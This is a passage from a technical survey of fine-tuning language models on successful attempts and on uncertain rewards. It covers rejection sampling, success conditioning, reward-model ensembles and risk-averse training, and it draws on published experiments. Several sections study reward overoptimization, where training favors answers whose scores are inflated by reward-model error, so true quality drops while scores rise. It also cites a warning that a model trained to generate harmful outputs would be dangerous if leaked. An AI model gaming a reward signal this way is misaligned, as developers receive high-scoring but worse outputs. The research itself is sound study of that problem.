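A common version of the method is rejection sampling followed by supervised training. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) defines this as sampling several attempts at each problem, keeping those with a correct final answer and fine-tuning on them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) repeated this process in rounds in *STaR*. In each round, a model wrote out its reasoning for each question, they fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that had led to correct answers, and the new model produced the data for the next round. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, got 36.6% right on a multiple-choice test of common sense when prompted with worked examples and 68.8% after this training.

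Decision Transformer, a sequence model for control problems, also learns from failed attempts. It trains on recorded attempts, each labeled with its return, the total reward it went on to earn. To use the model, one specifies a high return and takes the action the model predicts.

These methods condition literally. Levine's optimality variable is an invention, whereas here the success is an event that somebody recorded. Let q(s, a) be the probability of success after action a in state s if the reference model makes all later choices, and let v(s) be the average of q over the reference model's actions. By Bayes' rule, the policy that imitates successful attempts is

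π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · q(s, a) / v(s)

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls training on successful attempts "success conditioning". For single answers with a verifiable reward, it produces the filtered model, which would answer every training prompt correctly if the fit were exact. Here luck enters only through the model's own sampling, and the model can learn to repeat the choices that happened to succeed.

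A model trained on its successful attempts can learn bad reasoning, because a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Suppose that on five-way multiple-choice questions, half of a model's attempts reason soundly and always reach the right answer, while the other half guess and are right about 20% of the time. If training keeps only the attempts with right answers, a sixth of those kept are guesses. With yes-or-no questions it would be a third. Guessing right on one question doesn't help the model with the next. Zelikman and colleagues list tasks where guesses are often right as a limitation of their method. They also found that more random sampling made the problem worse, since it produced more right answers from wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the model's written working became increasingly meaningless. With their usual, less random sampling, filtering by answer did more good than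 harm. On questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the later reasoning higher.

### Asking for a high return

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that models prompted with a desired return can fail badly when the environment involves chance. Their smallest test has three actions. One always earns 1, and the other two are gambles. One gamble earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The training data are 100,000 steps of random choices. Among the attempts that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took this gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average. More data would not help, because the model has already correctly learned which actions tend to precede a return of 1.

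The experiments also included two games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to place a needed piece in the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games came from a near-optimal player and half from one who stacked pieces in that column, relying on the opponent to miss the block. In a short version of the tile puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the agent earned 1 for building a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The table shows average returns out of a maximum of 1. The value-based method estimates how good each action is instead of imitating, and ESPER is the proposed remedy.

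| Task | Return-conditioned | Value-based | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues report two figures for the return-conditioned model in Connect Four, at most 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in the main results. A simpler network with the same kind of training scored 0.24, so the lower figure is probably right. In 2048, the return-conditioned model performed the same whether it was trained on 5% of the data or all 5 million steps.

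They prove that such a model reliably gets the return it is asked for only if conditioning on that return leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. Exact conditioning and policy-only inference agree under the same condition.

ESPER therefore conditions on something that luck can't affect. One network sorts the recorded attempts into clusters, while a second predicts the environment's next state. Training penalizes the first network whenever knowing the cluster helps the second, so the clusters come to reflect the agent's actions rather than its luck. Each attempt is then labeled with its cluster's average return. In the gambling task, the safe action gets a label of 1 and the tempting gamble gets −2.5, so conditioning on 1 produces the safe action. ESPER's adversarial training is sensitive to settings. The method also needs a decent predictor of the environment, which is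 hard to build for a language model agent that deals with people.

### Why exact imitation of success can't backfire

Russo reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, even in a random environment. The proof relies on a quantity called action-influence, which measures how much the choice of action matters:

action-influence = (standard deviation of q / average of q)²

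Both are taken over the reference model's actions in a given state. If every action is equally likely to succeed, action-influence is zero.

Russo's example is a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers, where the first succeeds with probability 0.495 and the second with probability 0.505. A policy that pulls each lever half the time succeeds half the time. Of its successes, 49.5% come from the first lever and 50.5% from the second, so the success-conditioned policy pulls them in those proportions. Its success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. Always pulling the better lever would give 0.505, so success conditioning achieves only 1% of the possible improvement.

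The action-influence here is (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001, and the relative gain, 0.00005/0.5, is the same number. Russo proves that this is no coincidence. In every state, action-influence equals the relative gain from letting π₊ choose the next action. It also equals the χ² (chi-squared) divergence of π₊ from the reference model, where

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ Q(y) · (P(y)/Q(y) − 1)²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the gain can't be either. A standard argument extends this result from one action to the whole policy.

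The same algebra shows that success conditioning solves a trust-region problem, so it makes the best update within a limited distance of the current policy. Trust-region methods limit the distance because their estimate of the improvement is accurate only near that policy. Here the distance is the χ² divergence, averaged over the states that successful attempts visit, and the limit is the action-influence averaged in the same way. Developers usually choose this limit, but in this case the data determine it.

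The χ² divergence penalizes increases in the probability of actions that the reference model rarely takes much more heavily than KL does, so some preference-optimization methods use it as a penalty. In the formula for π₊, q is at most 1, so no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/v. If the reference model succeeds half the time, even an excellent action that it takes 1% of the time can rise to at most 2%.

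Repeating the procedure improves the policy further. In the bandit, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better lever by 0.505/0.495, so it takes about 230 rounds to choose it 99% of the time. After n rounds, the policy is proportional to π₀ · qⁿ, which is the tilted distribution for a reward of log q at β = 1/n. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that repeated success conditioning converges to an optimal policy if the starting policy gives every action some probability.

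Repeated success conditioning can make a good first choice less likely before making it more likely. In one of their examples, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, and any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time. Among random players, most winners started with a heart, so success conditioning lowers the probability of starting with a diamond from 1/2 to 1/3. The success rate still rises from 0.375 to 0.67, because a player who starts with a diamond now always chooses diamonds in the other two rounds. Conditioning on success again raises the probability of starting with a diamond back to 1/2.

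Russo's guarantee applies to exact conditioning, but a real model only approximates π₊. For single answers, the resulting error in the success rate is at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the model's excess training loss per answer. An excess loss of 0.02 allows an error of ten percentage points, which would more than cancel the gain in the bandit. Developers can at least compute the χ² divergence without new attempts to check how far training has moved the model, because a model that has hardly moved has improved very little.

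### How both results can be true

The gambling task of Paster and colleagues satisfies both theorems. If success means a return of exactly 1, the random policy succeeds half the time and the return-conditioned policy succeeds 83% of the time, so the success rate goes up, as Russo's theorem requires. The conditioned policy's average return is still −0.17, because this definition of success doesn't account for how much the gamble loses when it fails. The policy also doesn't reliably get the return it was asked for, since it misses 17% of the time.

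Russo guarantees that conditioning on an event improves on the policy that produced the data, as measured by that event's probability. Paster and colleagues want a policy that delivers the requested return, and they judge it against the best achievable performance. In 2048, where the return is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the probability of a win is also the expected return. Exact conditioning on a win therefore could not do worse than the recorded players did on average, but it could easily fall short of the best of them.

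### Keeping only the highest returns

When returns are graded, the developer must decide which attempts count as successes. Suppose a safe action always earns 5, while a gamble earns 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, for an average of 2. The agent initially chooses each half the time.

| Which attempts to keep | Probability of the safe action after training | Average return |
|---|---|---|
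| All | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Each with probability return/10 | 0.71 | 4.14 |
| Returns of 5 or more | 0.83 | 4.50 |
| Returns of 8 or more | 0 | 2.00 |

The second row uses Russo's faithful way of turning graded returns into successes and failures. It makes the success rate proportional to the average return, so the guarantee also applies to the return. A threshold of 5 does even better. A threshold of 8 selects the gamble every time. Training then doubled the success rate, the share of returns that were 8 or more, but reduced the average return by 43%.

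In Russo's formula for the trade-off, the gain from a threshold divided by the gain from faithful labels is the product of two factors. The first is the square root of the ratio of their action-influences, which measures how sharply the threshold separates the actions. The second is the correlation between how good the actions look under the threshold and how good they are. In the example, a threshold of 5 gives factors of 1.56 and 1. A threshold of 8 gives 2.33 and −1, because it separates the actions more sharply but ranks them in the wrong order.

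In a larger example, Russo uses 100 levers. One reliably returns about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often return close to 0 or 1. Faithful labels raise the probability of choosing the good lever only from 1% to 1.8%. Moderately high thresholds do much better, because the good lever nearly always passes. Very high thresholds favor the volatile levers, and the average return falls below its starting point.

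This is a cruder form of the optimistic backup's risk-seeking. An exponential average gives the safe action some credit for its return of 5, but a threshold of 8 gives it none. The problem doesn't affect a single answer scored by a fixed reward model, because that answer always gets the same score. Agents are vulnerable whenever their returns, such as revenue or running costs, vary for reasons outside their control.

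*SlimSearcher* (2026), a method for training web-search agents, shows how this kind of selection can easily happen unintentionally. Among the correct attempts at a question, it keeps the one with the lowest combined use of tool calls and tokens. An attempt may use few of them because the agent searched efficiently, or because the first search happened to find the right page and the agent didn't check it. The method favors both kinds of attempt. Comparing average use across attempts that took the same approach, in the spirit of ESPER, would help to distinguish them.

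### Easy prompts supply most of the successes

The tilt toward easy prompts under exact conditioning is harmless as long as the set of training prompts stays fixed. Filtering for success creates a new dataset, in which

P(prompt | success) = P(prompt) · v(prompt) / (average of v)

If a model answers two equally common prompts correctly with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, 90% of its correct answers come from the easier prompt. This shift toward the easier prompt is not an improvement, because training doesn't change which prompts the model receives. If the two prompts were instead two actions, the same shift would raise the success rate from 0.5 to 0.82.

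*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in MetaMathQA, a popular set of machine-written solutions to competition problems. The hardest of five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original set. After filtering, 51.1% of the problems at that level had no new solution, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the solutions. This happened because MetaMathQA's creators sampled the same number of attempts for every problem.

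The obvious remedy is to make more attempts at hard problems. Tong and colleagues tried two versions of this. One sampled until each problem had 40 correct solutions, and the other collected more for harder problems, up to 192 for the hardest. With about 590,000 examples in each dataset, both versions gave higher average accuracy on six benchmarks than ordinary filtering. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar scheme, with 2 attempts at every problem, 10 more at those still unsolved, and then 100 more at any that remain unsolved.

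SlimSearcher instead makes four attempts at each question, drops the question if all four succeed or all four fail, and otherwise keeps one solution. In the two-prompt example, each prompt survives 34% of the time, so the two contribute equally. The drawback is that the training data leaves out questions the model can't solve in four tries. Zelikman and colleagues ran into the same limit, as their loop stopped improving once the model could solve no new training problems.

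The tilt toward easy prompts may not be a fault. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the simplest policy-gradient method with rewards of 0 and 1 maximizes the average success rate over prompts. Collecting the same number of correct answers for each prompt instead maximizes the average logarithm of the success rate. Under the logarithm, a small gain on the hard prompt counts nine times as much as an equal gain on the easy one. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this or any other rescaling to the plain average. They add that, for a flexible enough model, answering every prompt correctly is optimal under all of them.

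Russo's analysis supports them up to a point. The first training step on pooled successes goes in the same direction as the simple policy gradient, but later steps on the same fixed dataset do not. The easy prompt still supplies 90% of the examples, even though the model has little left to learn from it. Tong and colleagues trained on fixed datasets, which may be why balancing the prompts helped them.

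### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A sequence model can also misjudge its luck because the people it learned from knew something it doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert doesn't have that knowledge. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. But when the model picks a box itself, it still predicts a prize with certainty, although its real chance is one half.

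Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what happens next. Ordinary conditioning updates the model's beliefs by

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor treats the action as a clue to θ. That is right when an expert who knows θ chose the action, and wrong when the model chose it. The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a), which removes the factor:

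P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The difference shows up in a bandit with five levers. The best lever pays off 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert pulls the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls a lever and wins nothing. The loss should divide by 3 the odds that this lever, rather than any particular other one, is the best. Ordinary conditioning also treats the pull itself as evidence and multiplies those odds by 6, so they double and the model becomes more confident in the lever after losing. Ortega and colleagues ran three sample runs of 20 pulls with each method. Ordinary conditioning settled on a wrong lever in two of them. When the model's pulls were treated as interventions, all three runs ended up mostly pulling the best lever.

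Choosing a goal is also an action, so the choice is not evidence about hidden circumstances. A model prompted with a high return still treats the request as evidence that those circumstances are favorable, which is another reason return-conditioned models can fall short of the requested return.

A language model can mistake its own guesses for evidence because everything it writes becomes part of the text it conditions on. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The text now resembles something written by a person who knew the author, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the conversation reveals the hidden facts anyway, and more when the conversation is ambiguous and the model can't find them out. Both groups tested the idea only in toy environments, so we don't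 know how much it contributes to false statements by large language models.

Ortega and colleagues describe one way to train out the fault, which they call counterfactual teaching. The model takes an action it has chosen, an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what the right action would have been, and training raises the probability of the expert's action. This requires an available expert, and they describe learning the same thing from recordings alone as an open problem.

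Douglas and colleagues retrained a small transformer on its own attempts to open a padlock with 15 switches. It had first learned from experts who knew the code, part of which changed from game to game. Retraining reduced the KL divergence between its predictions of success and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the retraining mainly corrected its predictions.

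That experiment kept the failed attempts and labeled them as failures, whereas rejection sampling would have discarded them. If the model in the two-box example were retrained only on its successes, every box it opened in the training data would still contain a prize. Similarly, a developer who keeps only correct answers will keep lucky guesses about authors, worded as confidently as answers that weren't guesses.

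Zelikman and colleagues also used problems that their model couldn't solve. They gave it the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and removed the hint from the training data. The model was then trained to imitate reasoning written with information it won't have when it solves new problems, which is the setup for self-delusion. Accuracy on the common-sense test still rose from 68.8% to 72.5%, but a model can become more accurate and remain overconfident in its reasoning.

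Reinforcement learning with a fact-checking reward counteracts the fault because it scores the model's own outputs. The KL penalty opposes this correction if the reference model seldom retracts a guess. Suppose the reference model retracts a wrong guess 1% of the time, and retracting earns 1 more in reward than carrying on. The tilted distribution then retracts 2.7% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 0.1.

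## Risk-seeking when the reward is uncertain

The gambles in the last two sections had known payoffs and uncertain outcomes. When a reward model scores a single answer, the outcome is known and the uncertainty is about how good it is. Control as inference treats this uncertainty much as exact conditioning treats luck, so it favors answers whose quality is uncertain. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't favor any single answer for this reason, but the effect can return when many similar answers each have their own scoring error.

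### Exponential utility and its sign

The simplest way to value an uncertain reward r is by its average. Exponential utility instead values it at

U = (1/η) · log E[exp(η · r)]

which is the sure reward that an agent would accept in exchange. The number η sets the agent's attitude to risk. Take a reward that is equally likely to be 0 or 2. At η = 2 its value is 1.66, so the agent would refuse a sure 1.5 and keep the gamble. At η = −2 the value falls to 0.34. As η approaches zero, the value approaches the average, 1.

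van den Broek, Wiegerinck and Kappen (2012), in *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control*, give an expansion that makes the role of the sign clear. They work with costs, so their signs are reversed, but in terms of rewards it says that for small η

U ≈ mean + (η/2) · variance

Variance in the reward raises U when η is positive and lowers it when η is negative. Unless the reward is certain, U provably increases with η, from the worst possible reward as η approaches −∞ to the best possible reward as η approaches ∞.

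In control as inference, η is 1/β, because the optimality variable has probability exp(r/β). The exponential average is therefore exponential utility with the positive, risk-seeking sign. The sign is fixed, because with a negative β a higher reward would count as evidence against optimality. Watson and colleagues' solver becomes more risk-seeking during a run, because it keeps re-estimating the temperature, which falls as the average cost falls. Van den Broek and colleagues find that, with quadratic costs, a sufficiently risk-averse controller has a different problem. It assigns an infinite cost to every plan, because rare large deviations dominate the average.

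An exponential average can arise without risk-seeking. In path integral control, noise and control act on the system in the same way, and the lowest achievable expected cost is an exponential average over the paths of the uncontrolled system. Like the average in the soft value V, this one doesn't imply risk-seeking, because the controller can produce the same movements as the noise. A language model chooses its answer but not how good that answer is, so an exponential average over that uncertainty is risk-seeking.

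### Optimistic and pessimistic rewards

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the reward model's single number with a probability distribution over rewards for each answer. They then average the probability of optimality over that distribution and apply Bayes' rule. The result is a tilted distribution in which each answer has the effective reward

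optimistic reward = β · log E[exp(r/β)]

If the reward is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ + σ²/(2β).

They derive a pessimistic counterpart by imagining an adversary who chooses a new distribution of rewards to make the answer look as bad as possible, but who has to pay β times the KL divergence from the original distribution. The adversary's best choice gives

pessimistic reward = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

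which is μ − σ²/(2β) in the Gaussian case. With μ = 1, σ² = 1 and β = 0.5, the optimistic reward is 2 and the pessimistic reward is 0. The adversary lowers the mean from 1 to −1 and pays a penalty of 1 for doing so. The optimistic formula behaves as though the agent could raise the mean to 3 for the same price. This is Levine's reading of exact conditioning again, with the reward in place of the environment. At β = 0.1, the same answer would have an optimistic reward of 6 and a pessimistic reward of −4.

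Hahami and colleagues describe the optimistic reward as the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model, given this definition of optimality and no concern for robustness. This is correct as a statement about the posterior, because among answers with the same average reward, one whose reward is more uncertain is more likely to have been the answer in a case that went extremely well. But a developer who wants high reward on average has no reason to favor uncertainty. Policy-only inference keeps beliefs about the reward fixed, which removes the variance bonus and leaves μ as the effective reward.

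Ordinary fine-tuning uses one point estimate of the reward, so it adds neither the bonus nor the penalty.

### How the bonus returns across many answers

A point estimate contains an error, and optimization favors the answers with the most flattering errors. Suppose that all the answers in some class have the same true reward. The reward model gives each one a score equal to that true reward plus an error of its own, and the errors are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance σ². Summed over many answers, these errors multiply the weight that tilting gives to the class by

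E[exp(error/β)] = exp(σ²/(2β²))

With σ² = 1 and β = 0.5, this factor is about 7.4. Adding the optimistic bonus, σ²/(2β), to the true reward of every answer would have the same effect. Training therefore favors regions where the reward model is noisy, even though its objective has no explicit term for uncertainty.

Suppose the reference model gives plain answers half the time and elaborate answers the other half. Plain answers have a true reward of 1, and the reward model scores them without error. Elaborate answers have a true reward of 0.5. The table shows the exact optimum at β = 0.5.

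| | Perfect scores for elaborate answers | Scores with error variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a plain answer | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Average score | 0.87 | 2.10 |
| Average true reward | 0.87 | 0.63 |

The reference model's average true reward is 0.75, so fine-tuning on the noisy scores makes the model worse, even though its average score more than doubles. The reward model scores elaborate answers correctly on average and isn't biased against plain ones.

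This result depends on several assumptions. The errors must be independent across answers. If the reward model overrated or underrated all elaborate answers by the same amount, the whole class would gain or lose together, and neither direction would be more likely. The class must also be large. At β = 0.5, it takes about 5,400 equally likely answers before the total weight is typically within 10% of the formula, and at β = 0.25 it takes nearly 900 million. With fewer answers, the total usually falls short, because the formula relies on rare, very large errors. (Errors with heavier tails than a Gaussian cause worse trouble, which needs separate treatment.)

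The least realistic assumption is that the fine-tuned model can raise the probability of each overrated answer separately. A neural network generalizes, so it may make elaborate answers more common without learning which ones the reward model overrates. If it could change only the total probability of each class, the optimum would depend on the average score of each class and the bonus would vanish. Real training is probably between these two cases. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, is more exposed to this effect because it selects individual answers.

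The argument also needs reward models to be noisier about some answers than others, and there is good evidence that they are. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. For the better of two answers to a prompt, the median variance across the ten models was between 3.81 and 5.14, depending on the type of prompt. Much of that variance is harmless, because raising the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. Such shifts cancel in the difference between the two answers' scores, whose variance averaged 2.37 for chat prompts but only 0.09 for reasoning prompts. If the two answers have independent errors of equal size, the variance per answer is half that, or about 1.2 for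 chat. These figures measure only the disagreement that comes from randomness in training, so they miss any error that all ten models share.

### Scoring with several reward models

If separately trained reward models make different errors, a developer can train several and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine them: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting λ times the variance from the mean. Suppose five reward models give an answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3. The mean is 1, the lowest score is −3, and with λ = 0.5 the variance-penalized score is −1.

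To measure true quality cheaply, Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers labeled by the larger one. Each ensemble had five of these smaller models, which differed only in the random seeds that determined the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

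With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised the final true score by about 30% over a single reward model, or about 75% with flipped labels. Using the lowest score or the variance penalty prevented any decline in true quality as n grew, but using the mean did not with flipped labels. Coste and colleagues also used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. With PPO, the two cautious scores reduced the decline without a KL penalty and eliminated it with a small one (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to eliminate the decline, a penalty large enough to noticeably reduce the final model's quality.

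Even simply averaging the scores of several reward models can help with the elaborate answers. If five reward models have independent errors with a variance of 1, their mean has an error variance of 0.2. The factor of 7.4 then falls to 1.5, and plain answers keep a probability of 0.65, close to the 0.73 they would have with perfect scores. But if half of the error variance is common to all five models, the mean has an error variance of 0.6, the factor is 3.3, and the probability of a plain answer falls to 0.45.

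In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model for each task. For each task and size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. They disagreed much more about answers that another reward model had selected, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. Two models from different runs picked different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

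Reward model ensembles were more reliable when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they shared one. On a summarization task, best-of-n sampling with a single large reward model produced summaries that beat the original model's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors, but a separate language model judge also favored the ensembles.

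All members of the ensemble shared some errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of the model's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long after training for quality and lost their numbers after training for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A variance penalty can't help when this happens because the members' reward estimates differ little.

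The evidence on how best to combine scores from several reward models is mixed. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between methods. Taking the mean was usually best or close to it, and taking the lowest score was worse overall. Coste and colleagues found that cautious methods did clearly better when labels were noisy. Reward models trained on comparisons can each add an arbitrary constant to all the scores for a prompt, which makes the lowest score across models meaningless and may affect these results. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by pushing the sum of each pair's scores toward zero during training.

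Pretraining each ensemble member separately also takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead gives all members a shared network with separate final layers, and uses the lowest score. However, the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members that share a network will also share many of their errors. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for a measure of uncertainty that takes little compute and can be added to an already trained reward model.

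### How large should the penalty be?

Hahami and colleagues show that all three ways of combining scores are versions of the pessimistic reward. It approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks. If the rewards are Gaussian, the pessimistic reward equals the variance-penalized score with λ = 1/(2β), so the developer wouldn't need to tune λ separately. The table applies this to the scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3.

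| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | −2.60 | −7.00 |

At β = 0.25, the Gaussian formula gives a score far below the lowest score from any reward model. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the formula as a default, because it is hard to estimate anything beyond the mean and variance from a handful of reward models. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of 71%.

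A second argument for the Gaussian penalty is that subtracting σ²/(2β) from every elaborate answer's score would exactly cancel the factor of 7.4, if σ² is the variance of the errors in the scores used for training. But the disagreement among reward models can differ from that variance. With five independent reward models, the models disagree with a variance of 1, while their mean has an error variance of only 0.2. The recommended penalty is then five times too large, and plain answers end up with a probability of 0.93 instead of 0.73. If half the error variance is shared, the models disagree with a variance of 0.5 and their mean has an error variance of 0.6, so the penalty is nearly right and the probability is 0.69. The correct λ depends on how much error the models share, which can't be inferred from their disagreement.

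Hahami and colleagues' main text contains no experiments, so we don't yet know whether λ = 1/(2β) works well in practice. They set the adversary's β equal to the KL coefficient "for simplicity" and acknowledge that the two serve different purposes. Their formula also requires variances that match the real size of the errors. Coste and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. The formula would set λ to 50 at the β of 0.01 that worked in their PPO runs, but a λ of 0.5 performed best in their best-of-n experiments. The two procedures aren't directly comparable, but a hundredfold gap suggests that developers should keep tuning λ.

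### Smaller changes where scores are noisy

Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty makes answers whose rewards are uncertain less probable, even if they are good. Banerjee and colleagues propose to keep the scores as they are and change the model less where the scores are unreliable. They aim to minimize the probability that the fine-tuned model has a lower true reward than the reference model.

The smallest example has three possible answers, and the one with the lowest true reward also has the noisiest score. The reference model picks each answer a third of the time. Over 1,000 random draws of the scores, optimization that ignored the noise produced a model worse than the reference 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for optimization that took the variances into account.

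The method limits how far the model can move, but it measures distance differently from the KL penalty. Let d be the list of changes in the answers' probabilities. If the errors are independent, the noise in the estimated improvement has variance

Σ d(y)² · σ²(y)

Banerjee and colleagues use this quantity as the distance, with an extra term for correlated errors. The best small update then changes each answer's probability in proportion to (score − baseline)/σ²(y), where the baseline keeps the probabilities summing to one. If one answer's error variance σ²(y) is four times another's, the same difference between score and baseline changes its probability a quarter as much, whether up or down. The local version of the KL penalty instead scales the change by the answer's probability under the reference model, regardless of how reliable the reward model is.

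They prove that, for Gaussian errors, no other quadratic measure of distance gives a lower risk of ending up worse than the reference model. The proof covers small updates that leave every answer with a positive probability, and assumes that the developer knows the variances. This measure of risk counts a tiny decline the same as a disastrous one. Estimating the variances from an ensemble brings back the problem of shared errors.

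### Rare harmful outputs

A developer may also worry about risk when the reward model is perfectly accurate. If a model scores −10 on one answer in a thousand and 1 on the rest, its average score is 0.989, so the failures barely lower the average. They would lower an exponential average even less.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst fraction α of cases. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) trained language models to increase CVaR. They began with ordinary RLHF on whole batches of answers so that the model could learn from its successes, then gradually dropped the highest-scoring answers from each batch until they were training only on the worst ones. They kept the KL penalty throughout.

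One task was to complete movie reviews in a positive tone, and two others were to continue internet comments without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the prompts with the worst starting scores for GPT-2. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary RLHF | Chaudhary and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Comments (Jigsaw data) | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
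| Comments (RealToxicityPrompts data) | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gain on movie reviews is uncertain, since scores varied between training runs with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. In a single run with the larger GPT-J, the score rose from −1.51 to −1.11. The models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews. A smaller α raised the average reward further but made this side effect worse.

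Training on the worst answers in a batch mostly means training on the hardest prompts, whereas keeping successful attempts tilts training toward easy ones. It doesn't address uncertainty about the reward, because the method uses the reward model's scores to find the worst answers and so will never select a harmful answer that scores highly. One of Chaudhary and colleagues' examples shows how far score and quality can diverge. The prompt calls a movie awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continues that the acting was fantastic and that it would watch the movie over and over. This continuation scored 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the ordinary model's.

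The developer has to choose α before training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this as a limitation of earlier methods and develops a version whose level of risk aversion can be adjusted when the model is used.

CVaR training has another weakness, which is that it can only learn from bad answers that the model actually produces. As the model improves, it produces fewer of them, so the remaining ones hardly ever appear in training. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, therefore train a second model to find them. Its target is

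probability under the current model · exp(−reward/T), rescaled to sum to one

where T is a separate temperature. This is the tilted distribution with the sign of the reward reversed, so the second model infers what the first would probably have written if things had gone badly. Training then lowers the first model's probability of writing those answers, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning.

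In a toy experiment, a small model completed the prompt "This man is a" with only two tokens, so the total probability of a swear word could be calculated exactly. Under standard reinforcement learning, this probability fell quickly and then leveled off. With the second model, it kept falling to a much lower level. The average reward was nearly the same in both cases.

Zhao and colleagues then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them designed to provoke bad answers. Their method achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the frequency of very low scores than standard methods, although half of its samples went to the second model and the main model received only half as many updates. The method also appeared to resist automated attacks better in a test with ten prompts. These experiments used fairly strong KL penalties (β = 0.2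 and β = 2). With weaker penalties, training took longer to settle and the method performed well below standard training with twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the second model is, in a sense, trained to be harmful, so a capable version would be dangerous if it leaked.

### Seeking risk on purpose

On a hard math problem, a model may find the correct solution only once in many attempts. A preference for risk can be useful here because the variation between attempts comes from the model's own choices.

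Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better*, build on a method called RS-GRPO. Ordinary group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses each answer's reward minus the group average as its advantage. RS-GRPO replaces this with

advantage = (1/η) · [exp(η · r) / (group average of exp(η · r)) − 1]

where a positive η means seeking risk. For rewards of 0 and 1, Yu and colleagues prove that this equals the ordinary advantage times a factor that depends on the share p of correct answers in the group:

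factor = (exp(η) − 1) / (η · (1 − p + p · exp(η)))

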